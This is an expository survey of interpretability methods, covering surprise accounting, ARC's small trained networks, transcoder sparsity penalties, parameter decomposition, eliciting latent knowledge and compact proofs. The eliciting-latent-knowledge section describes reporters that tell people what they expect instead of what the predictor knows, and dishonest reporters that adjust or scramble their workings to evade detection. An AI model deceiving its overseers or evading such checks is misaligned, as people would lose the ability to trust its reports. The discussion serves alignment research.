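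Minimum description length lets us choose any program that reproduces the data, while surprise accounting requires us to explain the circuit we were given. Applied to the circuit's 256 inputs and outputs, minimum description length selects a program that ignores its input and outputs TRUE. If the program has to consist of gates, it selects something like "x₁ OR NOT x₁". Both programs predict every output, but neither explains why a circuit with 15 gates in a particular arrangement behaves this way. In surprise accounting, simply asserting that the circuit always outputs TRUE would take as many bits as treating its 256 outputs as coincidences.

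The two approaches agree if we describe the circuit itself rather than its outputs. A circuit of this shape involves 45 yes-or-no choices, 15 for the types of gate and 30 for the possible NOTs. If we know that the last gate is an OR and that the bottom half negates the top half, we only have to list the 22 choices in the top half. This saves 23 bits, which is also the length of the explanation.

In June 2026, a researcher at ARC argued more generally that any network with a strange property has a lower Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces it) than it would otherwise have. Few networks have the property, so we can pick one out by its place in a list of those that do, which takes fewer bits than listing all its weights.

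But a short description can still be mostly noise. The 22 choices in the top half of the circuit were random and don't explain why the output is always TRUE. A related measure called sophistication separates structure from noise. It is the length of the shortest program that specifies a set containing the object, where the set captures all the object's structure and picking the object out of the set takes only random-looking bits. For the circuit, the set would be all circuits whose bottom half negates the top half and whose last gate is an OR. The researcher's best guess is that explanations should convey structure through some form of compression like this.

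Counting bits alone can still favour descriptions that are impractical to use. AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself, has a very short complete description: the rules of the games, the training algorithm and the random seed. But we would have to repeat the whole training run to use it. The researcher suggests that we may need a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run.

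### Forty bits for ten parameters

Training produces networks that nobody designed, so we can't look up how many bits of optimisation went into them. In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* released very small trained networks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters (weights), as test cases. ARC chose simple tasks for them, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

For a network that chooses among ten positions, ARC counts a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy as an explanation. Before any analysis, we might estimate that the network is right 10% of the time. If its accuracy turns out to be 95%, that estimate leaves a lot of surprise. ARC says we *fully understand* a network when we have a mechanistic estimate whose total surprise is no more than the bits of optimisation used to select the network.

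The networks for the second-largest number read one number at a time and keep a running state in d neurons. At each step, they update the state by

hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(Wʰʰhₜ + Wʰⁱxₜ)

where xₜ is the new number, the two W's are tables of weights, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. After the last number, a third table of weights turns the state into one score per position, and the highest score is the answer. For a sequence of n numbers, there are d + d² + nd parameters, so the smallest network that ARC describes in detail, with two neurons and two numbers, has 10.

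When there are only two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC's analysis led to a way to set the weights by hand so that the network always finds it. Suppose the numbers are 3 and then 5. The first neuron receives each number as it is, and the second receives it with its sign reversed, so after the first step they hold 3 and 0. At the second step, each neuron adds the other's old value to its new input and subtracts its own. The first neuron gets −3 + 0 + 5 = 2, and the second gets 3 − 0 − 5 = −2, which ReLU turns into 0. The scores are the differences between the neurons, 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first position, which holds the 3.

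The trained network has the same pattern of signs, but the sizes of its weights are less regular, and it gets about one pair in 13,000 wrong. To explain this, ARC plots the first number, x₀, against the second, x₁. The network divides this plane into six wedges that meet at the origin. Within each wedge, the difference between the two scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive and constant. The answer should change exactly where x₀ = x₁. That line runs through two wedges, and in both, a₀ and a₁ are equal to within about one part in 2,048 (2¹¹).

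The small mismatch tilts the boundary between the two answers by about 1/4,096 of a radian in each of the two wedges. Together, the wedges span 1/2,048 of a radian out of a full circle of 2π, or about one input in 13,000, which agrees with the measured error rate.

ARC counts the surprise of this explanation as follows:

1. It checks the signs of all 10 parameters, and whether each of the four weights between neurons is larger or smaller than 1 in size. These 14 checks cost 14 bits.
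2. In each of the four wedges away from the line, it checks which of a₀ and a₁ is larger. This costs 4 bits.
3. In each of the two wedges on the line, it checks that a₀ and a₁ match to within one part in 2¹¹. A match that close has about one chance in 2¹¹ of happening by luck, so each costs 11 bits, for a total of 22.

The total is 14 + 4 + 22 = 40 bits. Steps that would work for any weights, such as rescaling the neurons or deducing the wedges, add nothing to the total. Almost no surprise remains, because the calculation is nearly exact.

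ARC thinks that 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimisation, since training probably had to make a₀ and a₁ nearly equal to reach such a low error rate. That seems reasonable, but it isn't an independent check. Nobody measured the bits of optimisation, and the near-equality that accounts for most of the 40 bits is also the main evidence for how much optimisation there was. The size of the weights gives only an upper limit on that amount, which is 320 bits if each weight takes 32 bits to store.

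This explanation requires checking every wedge, much as a lookup table lists every input. That is fine with six wedges, but the number of wedges grows exponentially with depth. In a much deeper network, checking them all would take far more bits than the weights contain, and the result would not count as understanding even if every check were correct.

### Thirty-two parameters, then 432

The network with four neurons and three numbers has 32 parameters and an accuracy of 98.5%. Checking every case already takes too much computation at this size, so ARC looked for approximate symmetries, which let one check cover several cases. It produced two estimates of the accuracy, which use different symmetries and take different amounts of computation. ARC also used this analysis to build a version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time. It believes that it more or less fully understands the trained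 network, though it is less sure of this than it is for the smaller one. It doesn't make this claim about any larger network.

The next network that ARC studied closely has 16 neurons and 432 parameters. It reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC can say what some of its neurons do. Neuron 2 approximately stores the largest number before the latest one, or zero if none of those earlier numbers is positive. Neuron 4 stores how much the latest number raised that maximum. If the sequence begins 3, 5, 4, they hold 0 and 3 after the first number, 3 and 2 after the second, and 5 and 0 after the third.

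Three more neurons build on these two. Neuron 7 holds the maximum so far minus the latest number. Neurons 6 and 1 do the same, but each leaves one recent number out of the maximum. These "leave-one-out" maxima are useful for this task because the maximum falls only when we leave out the largest number, and it then falls to the second-largest. In the sequence 3, 5, 4, leaving out the 3 or the 4 gives a maximum of 5, but leaving out the 5 gives 4.

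ARC extended the idea by hand-building a network that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and is right 99% of the time. But it needs 22 neurons and the trained network has only 16, so the trained network can't work the same way throughout. ARC has not been able to match most of the trained neurons to the hand-built ones. The five neurons ARC understands have few strong connections, while most of the other 11 are connected much more densely. The descriptions are also approximate, and the errors are larger for neurons that build on other neurons.

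What ARC knows about these five neurons is not enough to derive the figure of 95.3%, or any other reasonable estimate, from the weights, though it would count as a success in many interpretability papers. ARC expects that deriving an estimate will require combining this analysis of neurons with the exhaustive checking that worked for the smaller networks, and automating most of it. It has challenged others to estimate the accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. To rule out lucky guesses, it suggests testing a method on many copies of the network with noise added to the weights.

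At least two readers worked on the 432-parameter network. One found that four of its neurons closely follow a simple formula. Each neuron's input from the previous state is a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, and the weights depend on how long ago the largest one arrived. The formula accounts for about 99% of the variation. But the reader found it mostly by watching the network run, and it doesn't show how the network keeps track of the second-largest number's position.

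The other reader, Keane, found that replacing every input except the two largest with zero raises the accuracy to 100%, so the network makes its mistakes when the smaller numbers interfere. Keane also found that ablating almost any neuron badly hurts accuracy, which suggests there is no small circuit to isolate.

Keane's main idea was to record which neurons ReLU sets to zero at each step. Once these are known, each step only multiplies and adds, so the remaining steps can be merged into a single linear one. The merged step is different for each of the 90 combinations of positions for the two largest numbers. Keane could then compare sequences in which the largest number comes first with those in which it comes second, and the network behaves quite differently in the two cases. This looks like progress, and it is closer to a derivation from the weights than the first reader's formula. But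 to estimate the accuracy from it, someone would still have to work out from the weights when each neuron is zero and how the eight smaller numbers disturb the result.

By late September 2026, ARC had not announced a solution, and its later posts mostly concern networks with random weights. In June, the ARC researcher who wrote about compression said that ARC didn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure and using it in an estimate. The researcher added that continued failure to find one would be a major warning sign.

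### Choosing the code

All of these totals depend on choices about how to count bits. Noticing the OR gate took one bit because ARC considered only ANDs and ORs and treated them as equally likely. If ARC had treated all 16 possible two-input gates as equally likely, it would have taken four bits. We could also count the bits needed to say which of the 15 gates we mean, which would add almost four more.

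The count for the 10-parameter network has the same problem. Swapping its two neurons changes the pattern of signs but not what the network does. Either pattern would therefore have worked equally well, and a stricter count would use one bit less for the signs.

Differences of a few bits are harmless, but a code chosen to game the score can make it meaningless. Suppose the code allows an explanation to be a single yes-or-no switch, where "yes" makes the estimation algorithm run the circuit on every input and report the result. The explanation is then one bit long and leaves no surprise, for a total of 1. The total is this low only because the score doesn't count the algorithm, which does the computation.

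The usual reply is to fix the code before looking at the network. For the circuit, this means choosing a reference class, such as all circuits of this shape with random gates and random NOTs, and setting the number of bits for each observation by how often it would hold in that class. We should also count anything built into the estimation algorithm specifically for this circuit. Under these rules, the switch no longer takes only a few bits, and the drop from 107 bits to 23 doesn't depend on whether the OR gate takes one bit or eight.

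That reply works well for comparing two explanations under the same code, but less well for deciding whether we fully understand a network. That requires comparing the total with the bits of optimisation, and a different reference class could change either number. ARC accepts that its choice of class was somewhat arbitrary and that it has no principled way to choose one. It would like to allow explanations that combine several classes, which would make the totals even harder to determine.

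Continuous inputs cause a further difficulty. The circuit has 256 possible inputs, so we can add up the surprise of 256 outputs. A network that reads real numbers has infinitely many possible inputs, so the remaining surprise would depend on how many we chose to count. In *AlgZoo*, ARC avoids this by measuring the surprise of a single number, the network's accuracy, given an estimate of it and the estimate's stated uncertainty. ARC has also shifted most of its effort to a second score, the error of an estimate for a given amount of computing, which is easier to work with and doesn't require choosing how much each gate should count against an explanation.

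## Do penalties on complexity make explanations more faithful?

Surprise accounting compares existing explanations. Researchers can also look for short explanations from the start by training a system to explain a network and adding a complexity penalty, a term that makes long, dense or slow solutions score worse. They hope the simplest explanation that fits the network will also be the true one. Researchers use such penalties when they train readable substitutes for parts of a network, and ARC considered using them for a system that would answer questions about what a network has computed.

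### What a sparsity penalty rewards

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a learned list, called a dictionary. A transcoder, like the cross-layer version described earlier, instead predicts a layer's output from its input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders on language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

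Both typically train on an objective of this form:

L = ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ(x)|

Here y is the correct output, ŷ is the dictionary's version of it, and fᵢ(x) is the activation of feature i on input x. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its size. This penalty adds up the strengths of the active features, but some variants come closer to counting them. Suppose each active feature adds 0.1 to the penalty. An input that needs three features then has a penalty of 0.3. Replacing them with a single feature that reconstructs the output equally well lowers the penalty by 0.2, whether or not the network contains anything like that feature.

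Olah (2025) argues in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that a poor choice of features matters much less for autoencoders than for transcoders. An autoencoder's features describe the activations, so a poor choice makes the description harder to read but not wrong. A transcoder's features stand in for steps in a computation. Different steps can lead to the same output, so a transcoder can match the network's output without showing how the network computes it.

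### A network that removes minus signs

Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, gives the example of a network that outputs the absolute value of each number in a list, so (0.5, −0.2, 0) becomes (0.5, 0.2, 0). The network needs two neurons for each number, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). One neuron passes on positive values and the other flips negative ones. Olah trained a transcoder on lists in which each number was either zero or a random value between −1 and 1, and it learned almost exactly these neurons.

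Olah then made one particular list, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear again and again in the training data. When p made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature that activates on p and outputs p. With made-up numbers, the feature might be

p × ReLU(2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − 5)

On p, the ReLU gives 2 × 3 − 5 = 1, so the feature outputs p. On (1, 1, 0, …), the sum inside the ReLU is −1, so the feature outputs zero. The ordinary features for the first three numbers were still present, but they had shifted so that they stayed inactive on p. The transcoder could therefore handle p with one active feature instead of three.

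Its output on p is correct, but the network has no special way of handling p. If the network had memorised p, the same feature would have been faithful. The objective can't distinguish these cases, because it only measures the output and the activity of the features.

Olah varied the frequency of p and the strength of the sparsity penalty, and found that the amount of memorisation depended on their product. So when the data contained repeats, a stronger penalty made the transcoder less faithful. Real training text contains many repeated passages, such as software licences, so this could easily happen outside a toy example.

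To fix this, Olah compared how the network and the transcoder respond to small changes. If we raise the first number in p by 0.01, the network's first output rises by 0.01 and the others stay the same. With the made-up feature above, all three outputs rise by 0.02. The full table of these responses is called the Jacobian. Olah penalised the difference between the two Jacobians, using random changes to the input to estimate it with little compute. This removed the memorisation feature, but the features for the first three numbers remained slightly distorted.

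Matching the Jacobian has limits as a remedy. A transcoder could learn features that respond steeply to changes but are barely active, which would help it match the Jacobian with little loss of sparsity. Matching the Jacobian perfectly would also be a mistake in a real network, where neurons often help represent several features at once. If a feature is spread over ten neurons, Olah expects one large effect from that feature and nine small effects from the other features those neurons represent. An explanation can leave out the small effects. Olah describes the results, which come from a single-layer network, as very preliminary.

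Still, the Jacobian gives the transcoder more facts about the network to match, and the false feature does not match them. The sparsity penalty could not have exposed the false feature, because that feature was the sparser option.

### Missing steps

Transcoders can also leave out steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a small logical network with a known mechanism. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder can contribute to the outputs of several layers. If the network computes an intermediate result in one layer and uses it in the next, the transcoder's early features can contribute the final result directly. The transcoder then needs fewer features in the later layer, which a sparsity penalty favours.

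The resulting graph shows several one-step routes to the answer, but the network took two or more steps. The graph would mislead anyone who wanted to know whether a model reaches an intermediate conclusion before answering. Each of the network's four inputs is either 1 or −1. A reader of the researchers' post suggested trying other values, on which the false mechanism might give different outputs.

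### Counting the dictionary too

The sparsity penalty applies only to active features, so adding features to the dictionary does not in itself increase the penalty. A larger dictionary can therefore replace one general feature with many specialised ones, which researchers call feature splitting. In the extreme case, it could have a separate feature for every training input.

One response, which Ayonrinde and colleagues proposed in 2024, is to score a dictionary by its description length. Suppose we want to describe a million inputs, and each feature takes 8,000 bits to define. For simplicity, we ignore how strongly each feature is active.

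| Dictionary | Bits to define the features | Bits to name the active ones | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 features, five active per input | 8 million | 50 million | 58 million |
| One feature for each input | 8 billion | 20 million | about 8 billion |

Naming one feature from a dictionary of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, and naming one from a dictionary of a million takes about 20. The larger dictionary is sparser and takes fewer bits per input, but its total description is much longer once we count the bits needed to describe the features themselves.

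However, this score wouldn't fix Olah's example. Adding a feature for p to the smaller dictionary takes 8,000 bits but saves about 20 bits each time p appears, because we name one feature instead of three. The feature therefore shortens the total description once p has appeared more than about 400 times, and if p made up 5% of the inputs, it would appear 50,000 times. The repetition is a real pattern in the data, so a short description of the activations should use it, even though the network doesn't.

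### Splitting up the weights

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, cite Ayonrinde and colleagues among their reasons to doubt that sparsity is a good guide to interpretability. They apply description length to the network's weights instead of its activations. Their method, a form of parameter decomposition, splits the weights into components with three properties:

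- **Faithfulness:** the components add up to the network's actual weights.
- **Minimality:** each input needs as few components as possible to reproduce the network's output.
- **Simplicity:** each component involves as little computation as possible. The method approximates this by the rank of the component's matrices, which is the number of independent directions they use.

Each property excludes some bad explanations. Without simplicity, for example, the whole network could count as a single component. "Faithfulness" here only means that the components have the correct sum, which doesn't guarantee that each one is a real mechanism. In some experiments, Braun and colleagues also trained the components to match activations inside the network, because the components might otherwise have produced the right outputs by a different computation. In three kinds of toy network with known mechanisms,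 the method recovered those mechanisms with small errors.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, show why these three properties are not enough. For each training input, we could invent a simple component that gives the right output and declare it the only one needed for that input. We could then add one leftover component so that all the components sum to the network's weights. The result would be a lookup table that needs only one component per input and gives the correct output for each, but we could build it without looking at how the network works.

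To exclude the lookup table, Bushnaq and colleagues require that we can remove the components an input doesn't need, fully or partly and in any combination, without changing the output. The lookup table fails this test because leaving in some of the components for other inputs would change the output. Two components that cancel each other out also fail, because we could remove both without changing the output, but not just one. An earlier method, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), removed components in random combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues added an algorithm that searches for the combinations that change the output most.

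They applied this to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split 24 of its weight matrices into 38,912 pieces, about 10,000 of which ended up in use. The model needed an average of 205 pieces per token. When they kept only the needed pieces, prediction error (cross-entropy loss) rose from 2.71 to 2.94, about the same as the original model's loss after 12% of its training.

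They also tested for feature splitting by allowing between half and four times as many pieces. The number in use, counted slightly differently, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. With transcoders, it grew roughly in line with dictionary size. The stable count is encouraging because splitting one mechanism into many special cases also threatened ARC's proposed anomaly detector.

The search for damaging combinations had less encouraging results. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the change in the model's predictions by the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical:

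| Steps of search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces completely change what the model predicts. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that it may be too much to require an explanation to pass every test that searches for such combinations, because a long enough search can combine many tiny, irrelevant effects into a large one. That is reasonable, but they can't yet say how much robustness is enough, and they think their method could achieve considerably more.

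The simplicity penalty also had to be changed, because a piece of the lowest possible rank can still contain two unrelated mechanisms if they act on different inputs. The researchers saw signs of this, so they added a penalty on how often each piece is used. They don't claim this is the best choice, and they know of no general measure of how simple a computation is. They also point out that a short description of the weights used on an input is not the same as a short description of what the network does with them.

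### The translator and the simulator

Penalties serve a different purpose in the vault example, where we want to ask the network about the diamond instead of studying its steps. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider training a second system, called a reporter, to answer questions using the activations of the network that predicts the video. People would train the reporter on simple cases where they could be sure what had happened, and it would then have to answer questions about cases they couldn't judge.

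Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could both answer every training question correctly:

- The **direct translator** finds the part of the predictor's computation that represents the diamond's location and puts it into human terms.
- The **human simulator** takes the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would say.

When a thief fools the camera, the translator outputs that the diamond is gone, while the simulator outputs that it is safe. The simulator's answer is plausible but unfaithful to the predictor's computation. If people mislabel some of the training data, the simulator even has an advantage, because it can copy their mistakes.

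Better data doesn't obviously solve the problem. A person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result, but the simulator could then imitate someone who has considered every trick a person might think of. It would still miss tampering based on physics that nobody understands. Christiano and colleagues therefore looked for a penalty that would favour the translator even if both reporters answered every training question correctly. They wanted a method that would work in the worst case, so for each proposal they tried to find a counterexample, however unlikely.

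### Penalising long reporters

A simulator has to contain a person's whole model of the world, while a translator only has to specify where each concept appears in the predictor. So the translator seems likely to be shorter, and a penalty on complexity should favour it.

A complexity penalty can fail when the predictor is very large. The simulator's length depends on the human model, so it can stay the same as the predictor grows. Suppose the simulator takes a million bits. If the predictor represents solid objects, the translator might take 100,000 bits. But if the predictor represents atoms or fields, the translator has to define a diamond or a person in those terms, which might take ten million bits, and the penalty would then favour the simulator.

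Christiano and colleagues make this more precise with the Game of Life. Their predictor tracks every cell, while people see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block. People think in terms of objects that stay still, flicker or move. To find an object, the translator has to store its exact pattern and compare that pattern with the grid cell by cell. The simulator needs only rules for how objects behave, such as "this kind moves diagonally", and can work with the coarse counts.

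The translator's code length and running time grow in proportion to the number of cells in the objects. Christiano and colleagues assume that the simulator's code length and running time grow more slowly, so for large enough objects the simulator is both shorter and faster. This shows that the ordering can reverse, but not that it would in a real network.

One reader objected that the human model might grow, because AI assistants could teach people more as the technology improved. The simulator would then have to grow too. That helps only if people can keep up with the predictor, but Christiano and colleagues argue that for some kinds of knowledge, training a network may be much more efficient than teaching people.

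### Penalising slow reporters

Penalizing slow computation looks more promising. To answer even one question, the simulator has to infer what a person would conclude from the whole video. The translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed about what happened.

But if the predictor has 10¹³ variables, just finding the relevant ones could take a long time, while the simulator might need little computation if the training questions are easy for people. Harder questions would help only if the translator could answer them and the simulator couldn't do so with little computation. Both might fail to decipher an encrypted message, for example. Christiano and colleagues considered this counterexample less decisive than the one to penalizing complexity, and thought a clever choice of training questions might overcome it.

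They also proposed penalising reporters that depend on variables the predictor computes late. The simulator needs the video, which the predictor computes last, but the translator can use the diamond's location, which the predictor computes earlier. The penalty would count the reporter's own computation plus the computation needed to produce everything it reads.

Suppose a robber takes the diamond and puts up a fake screen, which later rips on camera. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has inferred the theft. The simulator can't answer until it has processed the rest of the video, because its answer depends on whether a person would notice the theft.

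The counterexample is a robber who tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the robber controls the camera, a reporter can tell that people will believe the diamond is safe before it can tell whether the diamond is safe. It could save time by answering "safe" as soon as it establishes either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is. This reporter would be faster than the translator, but it would answer "safe" even when the diamond has been stolen. The penalty can select it if the shortcut ever saves time during training.

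### Looking for suspicious correlations

Another proposal was to compare a reporter's answers across many inputs. Suppose an innocent-looking action gives the vault's AI system a 49% chance of tampering successfully with the sensors and, independently, a 1% chance of really protecting the diamond. The diamond then looks safe about half the time. When it does, people who don't understand the action think tampering and real protection are equally likely explanations.

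The simulator copies this reasoning, so it reports tampering about 25% of the time and a safe diamond about 25% of the time. But it almost never reports both, since either one is enough to explain the video. If the two were independent, it would report both about 6% of the time. The translator's answers don't have this negative correlation, so penalizing the correlation would favour the translator.

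A dishonest reporter could adjust its answers to remove the correlation. It would need to know where people's predictions are wrong, but it might learn that from a model only slightly better than theirs, without running the full predictor many times. Christiano and colleagues considered this argument far from conclusive and thought some consistency check might still work.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also considers penalising reporters that work with many different predictors. A translator depends on the details of one predictor, while a simulator only needs to find the video. But a simulator could avoid the penalty by checking for those details and giving nonsense answers if they were different. If the predictor follows a few simple laws, as in a simulation of physics, storing enough information for this check might take very little code.

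Entrants in the Alignment Research Center's later competition for solutions suggested other tests, including some that penalise a reporter if it is useful for predicting human answers. *ELK prize results* explains that a simulator could get around these tests by scrambling its own workings. If simulation is much simpler and faster than translation, it can remain so even when scrambled.

### When a penalty helps

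About a year after the original report, Christiano wrote that approaches based on regularisation, the general name for adding such penalties, relied more on conditions that might not hold. A speed penalty, for example, works only if translation is faster than simulation, which depends on the predictor's size and the difficulty of the training questions. ARC had tried penalties first because they were simple and didn't require a theory of explanation. By the time Christiano wrote this, ARC was trying to define what it means for the diamond to appear on camera for the usual reason.

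There is little experimental evidence on whether any of these penalties would select a translator. In 2022, ARC expected ordinary training to work on toy versions of the vault, because it saw little reason for the simulator to be easier to learn in them. An experiment would be informative only if the predictor's concepts were hard to translate and people's judgements were easy to imitate, because success on an easier problem would not show that the penalty was responsible.

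A penalty selects the true mechanism only if every false mechanism that passes the other tests is penalised more. Adding tests can therefore help where a stronger penalty would make things worse. The Jacobian test helped in Olah's example, and removing components in any combination helped with the lookup table. Among explanations that pass demanding tests, a penalty can still remove unnecessary detail. But if a false explanation is still the shortest, as it may be, the penalty will favour it however many bits we use to measure the difference.

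As a practical compromise, Christiano and colleagues suggest training several reporters with different penalties and treating a plan as suspicious if any of them reports tampering. Only one reporter has to be right, so nobody needs to know in advance which penalty will work. The method would fail if every penalty selected a simulator, or if training encouraged any reporter to raise false alarms.

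## How much computing does a guaranteed explanation take?

Even a well-chosen penalty can't assure us that the explanation it selects is true. But if an explanation lets us prove how a network behaves on every input, it has captured at least that much about the network, however we found it. To get this guarantee, we have to find an explanation that supports a proof and then carry out every step of the proof. The computing needed to carry out the proof is easier to measure than the computing needed to find the explanation, because researchers have written and run such proofs for small networks.

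### The largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. They then tried to prove a minimum accuracy for each network.

Each proof consists of a program that computes a number from the network's weights and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. People write the argument only once, and running the program on a particular network completes the proof, so the proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the run. The number is a tight lower bound if it is close to the true accuracy and a vacuous one if it is close to zero, since accuracy is never negative.

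The simplest program runs the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million. This gives the exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%, and requires no understanding of the network, but it takes about 140 trillion operations.

A shorter proof has to use some knowledge of how the network works. These networks have a single attention layer, which divides its attention among the numbers in the sequence and adds up their contributions in those proportions. The network copies the numbers it attends to, and it gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. In the sequence 5, 20, 31, 9, nearly all the attention therefore goes to 31.

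Since the contributions are averaged, Gross and colleagues could prove that the network is right on this sequence if it is right on a set of simpler ones. These all contain 31, end in 9 and use at most one other number from the original, such as 5, 5, 31, 9 or 20, 31, 20, 9. A program that checks only such sequences needs about 34 million operations, four million times fewer than running the network on every input would take. The accuracy it guarantees is slightly lower, because it has to count a sequence as wrong whenever it can't rule out a mistake.

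Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies in all, and 100 of them were attempts to shorten the proof further. Some representative results, averaged over the 151 networks, are:

| Strategy | Operations | Lower bound on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Avoid checking every combination of three numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
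| The same, with the cheapest approximation of the attention scores | 2 million | 31.6% |
| The same, with a crude bound on a minor part of the network | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The three shortest proofs take about as long as one another here, but the cheaper approximations would save more in a larger network.

The savings grow quickly as the sequences get longer. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, running every possible sequence would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3 took. The strategy with at most three different numbers still proved an average accuracy of at least 88.4% in under two minutes. Testing a few thousand random sequences would give a much closer estimate of the accuracy, which is about 99.5%, but it couldn't rule out an unlucky sample.

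Gross and colleagues also suggest using the bound to grade an explanation. Some of their proofs rely on the claim that a single rule, "attend more to larger numbers", accounts for nearly all the attention scores. Among the 151 networks, proofs of the same length tended to give tighter bounds where this claim was more accurate. The comparison only works at a fixed length, because across all the strategies, proofs that relied on more understanding of the network were shorter and left more out, which made their bounds looser.

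### Why the bound loosens

A proof has to allow for the worst case wherever the explanation leaves something out. Suppose one part of a network adds between −5 and 5 to the score of the right answer, depending on the last number in the sequence, and another part always adds exactly the opposite, so together they add nothing. If we save time by finding the worst case for each part separately, we get −5 twice and have to allow for a loss of 10 that can never happen.

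We can avoid this mistake if we know that both parts depend on the last number. We work out how the first part varies with that number on average and move that variation to the second part, where it cancels, before looking for the worst cases. One of the short proofs gave a bound of 70.2% with this trick and 34.9% without it.

Most errors don't have such a clear pattern. To compute the attention scores, the networks in effect multiply four tables of weights together. Gross and colleagues described the main patterns in each table and treated the rest as error. In one network, this error changes the difference between two scores by less than 1.85. But to find that bound, we have to multiply the tables out, which a short proof is meant to avoid.

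When they instead worked out how much each table could magnify an error and multiplied the four results, they got a bound of about 43. A measure of each table's size that takes less computing gave 2,732, which is useless. These methods calculate the worst case, where each table produces the kind of error that the next one magnifies most. The real errors look like random noise and mostly cancel. A better method brought the bound down to 5.67, but the version fast enough for the shortest proofs gave 97.

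There may be no short reason why the noise cancels. If so, any proof must either do the full multiplication or assume the worst case, and the problem will grow with every layer. Gross and colleagues, whose work ARC funded, suggest replacing guarantees with heuristic estimates, which could assume that unexplained errors are unrelated to each other.

### Rectangles and rearrangements

Two follow-up studies applied the method to networks that had been harder to explain. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied networks that add numbers on a clock face with 59 hours, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. Earlier researchers had described the inputs and outputs of the networks' 512 neurons, but not how the neurons computed one from the other. Yip and colleagues found that groups of neurons approximate the area under a curve by adding up rectangles, one per neuron.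 The width of each rectangle comes from the neuron's weights, and the height is the curve's height at one point.

This makes it possible to bound the neurons' error without trying all the inputs. The curve's slope never exceeds 2, so the height of a rectangle can be wrong by at most twice the distance from the point where it touches the curve. Adding up these errors takes time proportional to the number of neurons. In the main example, the bounds for the four groups of neurons ranged from 48% to 70% of the area, while the true errors were between 3% and 5%. Some rectangles are too tall and others too short, so their errors partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues couldn't find a fast way to show by how much.

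Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to judge between rival explanations. Their networks take two of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects and output the result of combining them. Two earlier groups of researchers had explained such networks differently. Wu and colleagues found structure that both had missed, and used it as follows:

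1. They build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. They find how far the right answer's score is ahead of the others in the idealised network. The explanation implies a symmetry that makes this margin the same for all 14,400 pairs of inputs, so one run is enough.
3. They bound how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. If the margin is larger than this difference, the real network must also give the right answer.

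This took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for running every pair. It proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks and proved nothing for about half. Many of those in the second group differed from the explanation in ways that Wu and colleagues could identify, such as missing some of the neurons it requires, so the proofs had exposed gaps in the explanation.

One of the earlier explanations gave a bound of 0% for every network, although its observations about individual neurons were correct. Poor choices in turning an informal explanation into a proof can ruin the bound, so Wu and colleagues don't treat a vacuous bound as strong evidence against an explanation, though they do treat a tight bound as strong evidence for one. They think interventions can appear to support a wrong explanation. When they repeated an earlier study's interventions on a network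 that that study's explanation couldn't fit, the results pointed in the same direction as before.

This is a good argument for using both tests, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to grade any mechanistic explanation on accuracy and simplicity together. But a tight bound proves only how accurate the network is. A second explanation might support an equally short and tight proof, just as two algorithms can both pass every intervention.

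### Language models

For all these networks, people had to write the proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to build one automatically from a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but uses one set of features to reconstruct the activations of many layers at once. The proof follows the reconstruction error from layer to layer:

error after a layer ≤ K × (error before it) + new error

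Here K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. If K is 3 and each layer adds a new error of 0.1, the bound is 0.1 after the first layer, 0.4 after the second, 1.3 after the third and 4.0 after the fourth. For a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, the method gave a useful bound on a single block of neurons, but its bound on the whole model was too loose to rule anything out.

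Part of the new error arises because several features act on the same neuron and the proof treats only the strongest one exactly. A penalty on this overlap raised the strongest feature's average share from 30% to 80%, while reconstruction error rose by about 20%. The penalty was still not enough to give a bound on the whole model, but it is more promising than rewarding sparsity alone because it targets something that makes the proof fail.

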